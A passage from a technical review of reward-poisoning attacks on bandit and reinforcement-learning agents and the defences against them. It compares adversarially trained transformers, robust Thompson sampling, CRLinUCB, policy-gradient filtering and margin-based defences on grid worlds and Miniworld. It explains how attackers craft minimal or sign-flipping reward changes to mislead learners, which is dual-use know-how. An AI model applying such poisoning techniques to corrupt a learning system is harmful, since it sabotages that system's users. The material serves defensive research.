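The ordinary AT-DPT, trained on non-adaptive attackers, loses most of its protection when the attackers are adaptive. At ε = 0.4, its regret rises from 22.8 to 88.1, close to the 85.1 of trimmed-mean UCB and the 90.2 of Thompson sampling. Tramèr and colleagues describe the same failure in image classifiers, where training against a weak attack leaves a model vulnerable to stronger ones. The adaptive attackers in this test had trained alongside the other version of AT-DPT, so an attack tailored to the ordinary version might do more damage.

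The ordinary version keeps some of its advantage when the attacker poisons fewer steps. At ε = 0.1, its regret against adaptive attackers trained on AT-DPT was 44.6 ± 17.7, compared with 67.2 ± 17.1 for trimmed-mean UCB and 102.8 ± 27.1 for Thompson sampling. Its margin overlaps with that of trimmed-mean UCB, so only its lead over Thompson sampling is clear.

Training on adaptive attackers lowers AT-DPT's regret at ε = 0.4 to 37.1 ± 6.6. However, clean regret rises from 13.8 ± 1.2 to 21.3 ± 9.0, and regret against non-adaptive attackers trained on AT-DPT rises from 22.8 to 38.0. The increase in clean regret might be chance, given the wide margin, but clean regret also rose at ε = 0.1 (from 11.8 to 16.7) and at ε = 0.2 (from 12.4 to 18.8). Sasnauskas and colleagues suggest training one model on a mixture of attackers but leave this for future work.

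Which version is better therefore depends on the attacker. One way to avoid choosing a single attacker is to score each learner by the strongest attack that anyone has found. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) do this for image classifiers in *Adversarial Frontiers*. They run a pool of attacks and keep the smallest harmful change that any of them found for each picture. The equivalent for bandits would be to average the highest regret that any attacker caused on each bandit.

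A cruder version takes the highest figure in each row of the table. Thompson sampling then scores 106, DPT 98, trimmed-mean UCB and the ordinary AT-DPT 88 each, and AT-DPT with adaptive training 43. These figures are lower bounds on the worst case. The bound for AT-DPT is probably the loosest, because no attacker in the pool had trained against its finished weights.

### When a larger budget does less harm

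Sasnauskas and colleagues also varied B, with ε fixed at 0.4. All the trained attackers in the next table are non-adaptive and trained on Thompson sampling for 20 rounds. AT-DPT trained only on attackers with B = 1.

| Learner | B = 1 | B = 3 | B = 5 | Random shifts, B = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 30.1 ± 1.0 | 94.1 ± 3.8 | 65.3 ± 4.1 | 54.9 ± 10.4 |
| Trimmed-mean UCB | 34.3 ± 1.5 | 81.9 ± 4.4 | 82.0 ± 4.4 | 41.9 ± 6.5 |
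| DPT | 33.3 ± 2.1 | 61.4 ± 7.5 | 61.7 ± 9.3 | 58.3 ± 10.0 |
| AT-DPT (trained at B = 1) | 28.4 ± 1.5 | 34.1 ± 2.9 | 40.5 ± 3.5 | 69.8 ± 12.6 |

When the cap rises from 3 to 5, Thompson sampling's regret falls from 94 to 65. Its worst-case regret can't fall, because an attacker with a cap of 5 can still use the shifts that worked with a cap of 3. Carlini and colleagues treat a fall like this as a sign that the attack is probably flawed.

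The most likely flaw is that twenty rounds of training were enough for the B = 3 attackers but too few for the B = 5 attackers. When Sasnauskas and colleagues trained the B = 5 attackers for more rounds, the larger budget did lead to higher regret for Thompson sampling and DPT. The results for random attackers also support this explanation. At B = 5, trained attackers increased Thompson sampling's regret by only about 10 more than random ones did, which is within the margins of error, compared with about 60 more at B = 3.

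The under-trained attackers also change the ranking. Trimmed-mean UCB does better than Thompson sampling at B = 3 and worse at B = 5, so someone who tested only at B = 5 might conclude that trimming is harmful. Scionis and colleagues found that the budget also affects rankings of image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, changing the budget moved 17 defences by at least five places under one measure of the size of the attacker's changes to an image. They recommend comparing defences over a range of budgets. This comparison is informative only if the attack is near full strength at every budget, which was not the case in the bandit tests at B = 5.

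The last row of the table shows whether training against small shifts helps against larger ones. When B rises from 1 to 3, AT-DPT's regret goes from 28.4 to 34.1, while Thompson sampling's triples. An AT-DPT trained at B = 3 has a regret of about 30 against the same kind of attacker, so training at the wrong cap added only about 4 to the regret. This fits the idea that larger shifts are easier to recognise.

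Sasnauskas and colleagues take the results as evidence that robustness transfers to stronger attacks. That is reasonable for B = 3 but much less certain for B = 5, where the regret of 40.5 comes from under-trained attackers. Random shifts raise it to 69.8, the highest figure of any learner in that column. Their tables do not cover transfer in the opposite direction, which might be harder because a learner trained only on large shifts may not detect small ones that blend in with the noise.

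### Tuning the other learners

A defence can also look strong because the learners it is compared with have poor settings. Several robust learners take an assumed total attack budget as an input. In theory, this value should be at least as large as the real budget, but setting it that way worked badly in these tests.

Robust Thompson sampling, which Xu, Wang and Singh proposed in 2024, adds an allowance for tampering to ordinary Thompson sampling. The allowance can be set to the total amount of tampering, which at ε = 0.4 was about 120, or 0.6 for each poisoned step. If the user doesn't know the total, the recommended value is √(T ln K / K), which is 12.7 for 500 steps and five arms. Sasnauskas and colleagues found that both settings did worse than ordinary Thompson sampling, while an allowance of 0.5 did slightly better.

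At ε = 0.1, the version given the real total had a regret of about 94 under attack and 84 without an attack. The version for an unknown total had a regret of about 59 under attack and 49 without. The tuned version's regret was about 27 under attack and 10.5 without, compared with 28.4 and 8.9 for ordinary Thompson sampling.

The allowance in robust elimination, which is C/N after N pulls of an arm, shows why a large C fails in such a short run. If the learner divides 500 steps equally among five arms, it pulls each one 100 times, and with C = 120 the allowance is still 1.2 at the end. The true means all lie between 0 and 1, so the learner never has enough evidence to reject an arm. With C = 0.5, the allowance after 100 pulls is only 0.005, which has almost no effect. Tuning therefore improved robust Thompson sampling mainly by removing its protection.

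CRLinUCB, whose exploration bonus grows with an assumed limit on the budget, has the same problem. In the first tests, this limit was εBT, which is 600 at ε = 0.4. Average regret was 108 against attackers trained on LinUCB and 111 with no attack. The attack made little difference because the bonus was so large that rewards hardly affected the learner's choices. Dividing the limit by the number of steps reduced it to 1.2, and regret fell to 35.6 under attack and 2.9 without one. Sasnauskas and colleagues say the smaller limit is close to the values in Ding and colleagues' own experiments.

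These failures don't contradict the theory. With two features, 500 steps and a budget of 600, Ding and colleagues' regret bound is in the tens of thousands, leaving out constants and logarithms, which is too large to be useful for a run this short. The theorem also requires rewards to stay between 0 and 1 even after tampering, but the rewards in these tests are normally distributed and therefore unbounded. A worst-case setting has to cover every attack within the budget, and the resulting loss of performance may be worth accepting only in a much longer run.

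crUCB uses a trimmed mean that discards at least one reward from each end, so an arm pulled only once has no rewards left to average. If the program then records an average of zero, the arm gets a very low score and the learner may abandon it. Sasnauskas and colleagues changed the exploration bonus so that it stays infinite until some rewards remain after trimming. At ε = 0.4, the learner must therefore pull every arm at least five times. With the settings for ε = 0.1, the change reduced clean regret from 79.3 to 9.2.

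Using the tuned versions made the comparison much fairer. At ε = 0.1, AT-DPT's regret of about 14 is a much larger improvement on 94 than on 27. The other learners were still less prepared, since they had only a few settings adjusted while AT-DPT trained on hundreds of simulated attackers. Tuning against a particular attacker, like training against one, also may not help against others. When adaptive attackers trained on Thompson sampling poisoned 10% of steps, the tuned robust version had a regret of 91.7, and the ordinary version 91.0.

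## Defences for multi-step tasks and their grid-world results

In a bandit, a misled learner can recover by pulling the neglected arm a few more times. In a task with several states, it must first return to the states it has stopped visiting, and random exploration may almost never reach them if they are many steps away. Defences for these tasks borrow ideas from bandits but are more complex. Each assumes a particular attacker: one who makes the smallest change that achieves their goal, one who corrupts a limited share of episodes, or one with a limited total budget.

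### Working backwards from the smallest change

In *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021) put no limit on the size of the attack, but assume that the attacker changes the rewards no more than it needs to. The attacker knows the whole task and edits the task's reward table once, before learning starts, so there is no poisoned fraction or total budget over a run. The learner calculates a policy from the edited table and the true transition probabilities.

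A policy's score here is its expected discounted reward multiplied by 1 − γ, which puts it on the scale of the reward for a single step. If R is the true table and R̂ the poisoned one, the attacker chooses R̂ to

minimise ‖R̂ − R‖, provided that under R̂ the target policy outscores every other deterministic policy by at least m.

‖R̂ − R‖ is the length of the vector of changes, which has one entry for each action in each state, and m is a margin set by the attacker (ε in the paper). The attacker only has to check the target's neighbours, which are the policies that differ from it in a single state.

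An attacker that changes the rewards as little as possible makes an action look worse only until the margin m is reached. So if the attack had to make an action look worse, the neighbouring policy that takes it scores exactly m below the target policy. The learner can look for these exact differences and treat the corresponding actions as suspects, since the true rewards may have favoured them.

In the two-arm example, the true rewards are 0.8 and 0.5. To make the second arm lead by 0.1 with the smallest change, the attacker takes 0.2 off the first arm and adds 0.2 to the second, so the learner sees 0.6 and 0.7. A learner that knows the margin can work out that the true rewards are 0.6 + x and 0.7 − x, where x is an unknown number of zero or more. If it pulls the second arm more often than the first, its true reward could be arbitrarily low, because x might be very large. If it pulls both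 equally often, x cancels out and the learner earns an average of 0.65 per pull. No other mixture guarantees as much. Without the defence, the learner would earn 0.5 per pull.

With several states, a policy's occupancy takes the place of an arm's share of the pulls. It records the discounted share of time that the policy spends taking each action in each state. Banihashem and colleagues prove that the possible true tables are exactly those of the form

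R = R̂ + Σ α(s, a) × (neighbour's occupancy − target's occupancy),

where the sum runs over the suspect actions and each α(s, a) is an unknown number of zero or more. The defence considers only policies whose own occupancy has a dot product of at least zero with each of these differences, and picks the one with the highest score under R̂. The unknown terms can then only raise its true score, so that score is at least as high as the poisoned one, which the learner can calculate. The constraints and the score are all linear in the occupancy, so a computer can solve the problem efficiently.

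This guarantee does not show that the defence beats obeying the attacker. For that, Banihashem and colleagues compare how far each policy's true score falls below the best possible. If actions do not affect which state comes next, the defence's loss is at most

½ × (target's loss + m) + (defence's shortfall from the target under R̂ − m),

or that shortfall itself, if it is larger. In the two-arm example this gives ½ × 0.4 + (0.05 − 0.1) = 0.15, exactly what the defence loses, while the target policy loses 0.3. The bound weakens as actions have more influence on the next state, and it may not hold at all in tasks where they have a lot. When its main condition fails, some true reward table that fits the evidence makes the defence worse than the target policy, by as much as one likes.

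### Guessing the margin

A learner that doesn't know the attacker's margin can set an upper limit, u, on it. The learner then finds the target's smallest lead over any neighbour and, if that lead is no larger than u, treats it as the margin.

| | u is at least the smallest lead | u is below the smallest lead |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards are poisoned | Same defence as with a known margin | Learner follows the attacker's target |
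| Rewards are genuine | Learner distrusts its best policy | Learner follows its best policy |

If there was an attack, the learner therefore loses no reward by over-estimating the margin, but loses all protection by under-estimating it. However, the learner can't tell which row of the table applies. If 0.6 and 0.7 were genuine rewards, a learner that assumed an attack would still split its pulls equally and lose an average of 0.05 per pull.

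An attacker who knows u can choose a margin just above it, often by changing the rewards only slightly more. In the two-arm example with u = 0.2, the attacker would have to change each reward by just over 0.25 instead of 0.2.

An attacker who changes rewards more than necessary can do worse damage. Suppose a third arm has a true reward of 0.4, and the attacker cuts the first arm's reward from 0.8 to 0.3 and changes nothing else. The observed rewards are then 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4. The second arm's smallest lead is 0.1, over the third, so the learner treats only the third arm as possibly affected by the attack. It splits its pulls evenly between the second and third arms and earns 0.45, less than the 0.5 it would have earned with no defence. Banihashem and colleagues leave attackers who anticipate the defence to future work.

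*Online Defense Strategies for Reinforcement Learning Against Adaptive Reward Poisoning* (Nika, Singla and Radanovic, 2023) treats defence as a game played over T rounds against an adaptive attacker. One of its algorithms, Exp3-DARP, learns which setting of the defence to use with Exp3, a bandit algorithm designed for rewards that an adversary may choose. Its regret, the total shortfall relative to the best fixed setting, grows like √T, so the average shortfall per round shrinks to zero as T grows. This guarantee is only as useful as the best fixed setting, which may perform poorly against an attacker who keeps adapting.

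### Tests on small tasks

Banihashem and colleagues first tested their defence on a chain of four states, where each move went in the intended direction 90% of the time. The best policy scored 0.34, the attacker's target −0.42 and the defence 0.03. The defence recovered about 60% of the loss by differing from the target in only one state, where it took the opposite action 94% of the time. Its score under the poisoned rewards was also 0.03, so its true score was barely above the guaranteed minimum.

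They also used a navigation task with nine states and a grid world with 18 squares, and varied both m and u between 0.05 and 0.95. The target policy scored −0.26 in the navigation task, where the best policy scored 0.45, and −1.75 in the grid world, where the best policy scored −0.70. Whenever u was at least m, the defence scored well above the target policy, even though the bound on its loss may not apply in these tasks because actions clearly affect the next state.

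The method depends on exact differences, which noise destroys. Noise added to the rewards after the attacker's calculation hid some of the suspect actions from the learner. Noise added before it did less harm, since the attacker still produced exact margins. Accepting any difference within 0.1 of the margin, instead of within 0.0001, helped when there was noise but could lower the score when there was none, because innocent actions then looked suspicious. The defence still beat the target policy in all of these tests. A learner that has to estimate rewards from samples would always face this kind of noise, so the results without noise probably overstate how well the method works.

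### Corrupting a share of the episodes

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption*, assume a much less restricted attacker. It sees every state, action and reward, and can replace both the reward and the next state with any values. Its only limit is the share of episodes it may corrupt, called f here and ε in the paper. This share differs from the poisoned fraction of steps, because a single false reward makes an episode count as corrupted.

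No learner can fully overcome this attacker, even with unlimited data. Zhang, Chen and colleagues prove that for any algorithm there is a task in which, with probability at least 1/4, its policy earns more than f/(2(1 − γ)) less total discounted reward than the best policy. The proof uses two tasks that the attacker can make look alike. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the most a policy can earn is 1/(1 − γ), so the bound on the loss is a fraction f/2 of that maximum.

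They then show that natural policy gradient (NPG), a standard method with no special defence, already has some resistance. It works as follows.

1. Run a batch of episodes with the current policy, and record a state, an action and an estimate of the total reward that follows.
2. Fit a linear formula that predicts this total from features of the state and action.
3. Multiply each action's probability by e^(η × prediction), where η sets the size of the step, and rescale the probabilities to add up to 1.
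4. Go back to step 1. At the end, use an equal mixture of all the policies produced along the way.

If the false rewards stay in the same range as genuine ones, a share f of false episodes adds at most order f to the squared error of the predictions. The final policy then falls short by order √f. The learner does not need to know f.

But the other factors in the bound are large. For a task with a separate table entry for each state and action, the bound is √(Aκf/(1 − γ)⁵), leaving out constants and logarithms, where A is the number of actions and κ measures how poorly the starting points of the training episodes cover the states that the best policy visits. With four actions, γ = 0.9, the ideal κ of 1 and 1% of episodes corrupted, the bound is about 63, although no policy can earn more than 10. It drops below 10 only when f is under 0.025%. The theorem is therefore better evidence of how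 the damage grows with f than of safety at any realistic level of corruption.

If false rewards can be of any size, one corrupted episode can ruin the linear fit. Filtered Policy Gradient (FPG) replaces the ordinary fit with a robust one called SEVER. SEVER repeatedly fits the formula, calculates how each episode would adjust it, finds the direction in which these adjustments vary most, and discards some of the episodes with the most extreme adjustments in that direction. It stops once the remaining adjustments are similar enough. The shortfall is then of order f^(1/4). For f = 1%, f^(1/4) is 0.32 and √f is 0.1.

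Both guarantees require starting points that already cover the important states. A version that explores for itself has a shortfall of order d²f^(1/7), where d is the number of features, and its settings depend on f. When f is 1%, f^(1/7) is already about 0.5, and this is then multiplied by d².

The experiments used six simulated robot tasks with 1% of episodes corrupted. In those episodes the attacker reversed the sign of each reward and multiplied it by a constant between 1 and 64, chosen to do the most damage to each learner. TRPO, a deep-learning relative of NPG, failed completely in every task, while TRPO with FPG's filter did about as well as plain TRPO without an attack. In the hardest task, controlling a humanoid, plain TRPO withstood constants of up to 4, which fits the theorem about small false rewards. With a constant of 100, the attacker taught the Half-Cheetah robot to run backwards.

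The attack had only one adjustable setting, a constant, and the filter detected false episodes more easily as this constant grew. Xu and colleagues, who found that reversing rewards did far less harm than penalising particular actions, would regard this as a weak test. The experiments did not include an attack tailored to FPG, which might use moderate changes that are consistent with one another.

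### Exploring under a total budget

The elimination algorithms that protect bandit learners fail in tasks with many steps because they try every remaining option equally often. If reaching a reward takes 20 correct choices in a row, each between two actions, a learner that picks at random reaches it in about one episode in a million. In *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning*, Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues (2019) prove that the regret of simple elimination can grow exponentially with the length of an episode. Optimistic methods like UCB explore much faster, but early false rewards can mislead them permanently.

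Their solution combines the two approaches. As in the earlier defence for bandits, the learner runs many copies of an algorithm and uses some so rarely that little of the tampering reaches them. These copies rule out actions, and the less protected copies choose optimistically among the rest.

But two copies may follow different routes, and a copy can't correct mistakes about states it never visits. The algorithm therefore sometimes switches to a better-protected copy partway through an episode, so that this copy learns about the states the other one visits. Each copy also checks its own estimates against estimates from all the data, with wider error margins to allow for tampering.

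The adversary decides whether and how to corrupt an episode before it begins, as in the corruption model, and may alter transitions as well as rewards. Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues count corrupted episodes instead of adding up the changes. With E corrupted episodes, S states, A actions and T steps in total, regret is of order

(E + 1) × (√(SAT) + AS(E + S)),

leaving out logarithms and powers of the episode length. For a 5 × 5 grid with five actions and a million steps, this exceeds a million, the most a learner could lose with rewards between 0 and 1, at about 50 corrupted episodes. If each episode has 200 steps, that is 1% of them.

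*Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Du and Jamieson, 2021) replaces this multiplication with addition and measures the size of the changes. If the attacker alters only rewards and commits before seeing the learner's policy, regret is of order √T + C, where T is now the number of episodes and the bound leaves out the size of the task. If the attacker sees each action first, a second algorithm has regret of order √T + C². These extra terms grow with C in the same way as those for bandit learners that don't know the budget. Tampering with transitions is more harmful, and the first bound gains a C² term if reward and transition changes both add up to C.

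The improvement comes from treating every policy as an arm and sampling the more promising ones more often. One episode gives information about many policies, so the learner doesn't have to try each separately. But the 5 × 5 grid has about 3 × 10¹⁷ policies, even counting only those that always take the same action in a given square, and the exploration step is computationally inefficient. Sasnauskas and colleagues left this method and the layered one out of their experiments, saying that such algorithms usually have no practical implementation.

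### A grid with two goals

Sasnauskas and colleagues compared DPT and AT-DPT, the version trained against simulated attackers, with NPG and ordinary Q-learning in a grid world called Darkroom2. It is a 5 × 5 grid with two hidden goals. One gives a reward of 1 on every step the agent spends there, the other gives 2, and all other squares give 0. The agent sees only its own position and can move in four directions or stay put. Over 200 steps, a perfect agent would earn a little under 400, and one that went straight to the lower-reward goal and stayed there would earn a little under 200.

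The attackers were non-adaptive. Each had a table with an entry for every action in every square, and could change a reward only by −1, 0 or +1. Each learner faced attackers trained against it. The table below shows the average true reward per episode, with margins of error from about 4 to 20.

| Learner | Clean | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPT | 307 | 199 | 172 | 144 |
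| AT-DPT | 267 to 280 | 270 | 261 | 242 |
| NPG | 242 | 248 | 240 | 229 |
| Q-learning | 226 to 266 | 264 | 246 | 225 |

DPT performs best of the learners when there is no attack but worst under attack. With 40% of steps poisoned, it earns less reward than it would by staying on the smaller goal. AT-DPT's score falls by at most 25 under attack, but its clean score is 27 to 39 below DPT's. In the bandit tests, adversarial training against non-adaptive attackers reduced clean performance much less.

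Sasnauskas and colleagues illustrate an attack from partway through AT-DPT's training, in which the attacker added 1 to the reward at the better goal, so the agent saw 3 instead of 2. This would have made the goal more attractive to a learner that relies on averages. But a reward of 3 had never appeared in the model's original training, and the model responded by settling in a square with a low reward. After another round of training, the same attack no longer affected it.

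A fixed filter could have stopped this. *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* (Tashman and Cherkaoui, 2026) clips rewards and filters out statistical outliers to defend a learner that controls a wireless network. Clipping Darkroom2's rewards to between 0 and 2 would turn the false 3 back into a 2, but it would not catch a false 1 on an empty square, because the smaller goal also gives a reward of 1.

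### Why the attacks were weak

The attacker was limited mainly by the per-step cap b of 1. The cap B on the norm of the attack vector was 10, compared with 3 in most of the bandit tests, and it barely constrained the attack. The attacker's table has 125 entries, and changing every one by 1 would give a norm of only 11.2. A cap of 10 allows 100 of them to change by 1.

With that cap and 40% of steps poisoned, the attacker can lower the better goal's average reward from 2 to 1.6 and raise the smaller goal's from 1 to 1.4. The better goal keeps the higher average as long as fewer than half the steps are poisoned. In the bandit tests, the attacker could shift an arm's average reward by up to 1.2, while the best arm led the second-best by only 0.17 on average.

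The sparse rewards also limit what the attacker can do. Most squares give no reward, so there is nothing to take away from them, and a false 1 on an empty square raises its average to at most 0.4. Because genuine rewards in Darkroom2 have no noise, the most common reward at each square is the true one as long as ε is below one half. A learner that used the most common value could therefore undo the attack after enough visits. Rangi and colleagues found that attackers can't force some policies when rewards are bounded, which also suggests that the attack is limited, although Darkroom2's attackers aimed only to lower the true reward.

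These limits protect a learner with plenty of data. But DPT tries to identify the task from a handful of rewards, so a single false 1 can make an empty square look like a goal. A learner that discounts future rewards heavily is also at some risk. With a discount factor of 0.9, the better goal is normally worth six extra steps, but only one when the average rewards are 1.6 and 1.4.

Sasnauskas and colleagues relate NPG's results to the theorem about its natural robustness, but the theorem can't explain them because it applies only when a limited share of episodes is corrupted. When each step has even a 10% chance of being poisoned, fewer than one in a billion 200-step episodes has no poisoned steps. Some of the attacker's changes are zero, but an agent that stays on a tampered square will still receive false rewards in practically every episode. A more likely reason for the results is that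 the attack changes each square's average reward only slightly.

### Unequal training

Attackers trained on Q-learning had almost no effect at any of the three fractions. Q-learning's score under attack falls from 264 to 225 as ε rises, but its clean scores, from runs without poisoned rewards, fall almost identically, from 266 to 242 to 226. Something other than the poisoning must therefore have changed between the runs.

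The attackers trained against NPG and Q-learning had only five rounds of training, while those trained against DPT and AT-DPT had 300 according to the results tables (the text gives 400). At ε = 0.4, attackers trained against AT-DPT cut Q-learning's score to 198, well below the 225 it earned against its own attackers. The attackers tailored to Q-learning had therefore missed a better attack, as tailored attackers also had in the bandit tests.

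At ε = 0.4, each learner's lowest score against any attacker is 239 for AT-DPT, 228 for NPG, 198 for Q-learning and 144 for DPT. The margins of error for AT-DPT and NPG overlap, and NPG has not been tested against a well-trained attacker that was trained on NPG itself. At ε = 0.1, Q-learning has a higher average than AT-DPT against three of the four kinds of trained attacker, but these differences are also within the margins of error. Against attackers trained on AT-DPT, for example, Q-learning earns 280 and AT-DPT earns 270.

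The learners also had unequal preparation. NPG and Q-learning started untrained in each grid and ran for 100 episodes, or 20,000 steps, before they were scored. AT-DPT was scored on a single episode of 200 steps, including the time it spent looking for the goal. Its advantage is that it does about as well as NPG, or slightly better, with a hundredth of the experience in that grid. It can do this because it was trained earlier on similar grids with the correct actions supplied.

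Errors in those supplied actions can lower AT-DPT's score more than the attack does. With 10% of the actions wrong, its score at ε = 0.4 falls from 242 to 225, level with NPG. With 30% wrong, it falls to 179, and the clean score is only 191. An operator without a reliable source of correct actions might therefore do better with NPG, if there is time to run 100 episodes.

None of the attackers in the grid-world tests were adaptive. Adaptive attacks did far more harm to the ordinary AT-DPT in the bandit tests and worked much faster in the tests by Zhang and colleagues, so the grid-world scores may be well above the worst case.

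### Navigating from images

Sasnauskas and colleagues also used Miniworld, a 3D environment where the agent sees 25 × 25-pixel images. One of four coloured boxes is the goal, and the agent earns 1 for every step, out of 250, that it spends beside that box. At ε = 0.4, AT-DPT earned 105 and DPT earned 70, each against its own attackers. PPO, a standard deep-learning method that again had 100 episodes to learn first, earned about 84 against either kind of attacker, compared with 124 without an attack.

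At ε = 0.1, PPO did slightly better than AT-DPT against both kinds of trained attacker. None of the attackers had trained against PPO, and random changes at ε = 0.1 reduced its score to 102, while the trained attackers left it at 116 or more. AT-DPT's margins of error were between 12 and 19 under trained attackers, so its lead over DPT at ε = 0.4 is clear only against the attackers trained against DPT, where AT-DPT earned 117.
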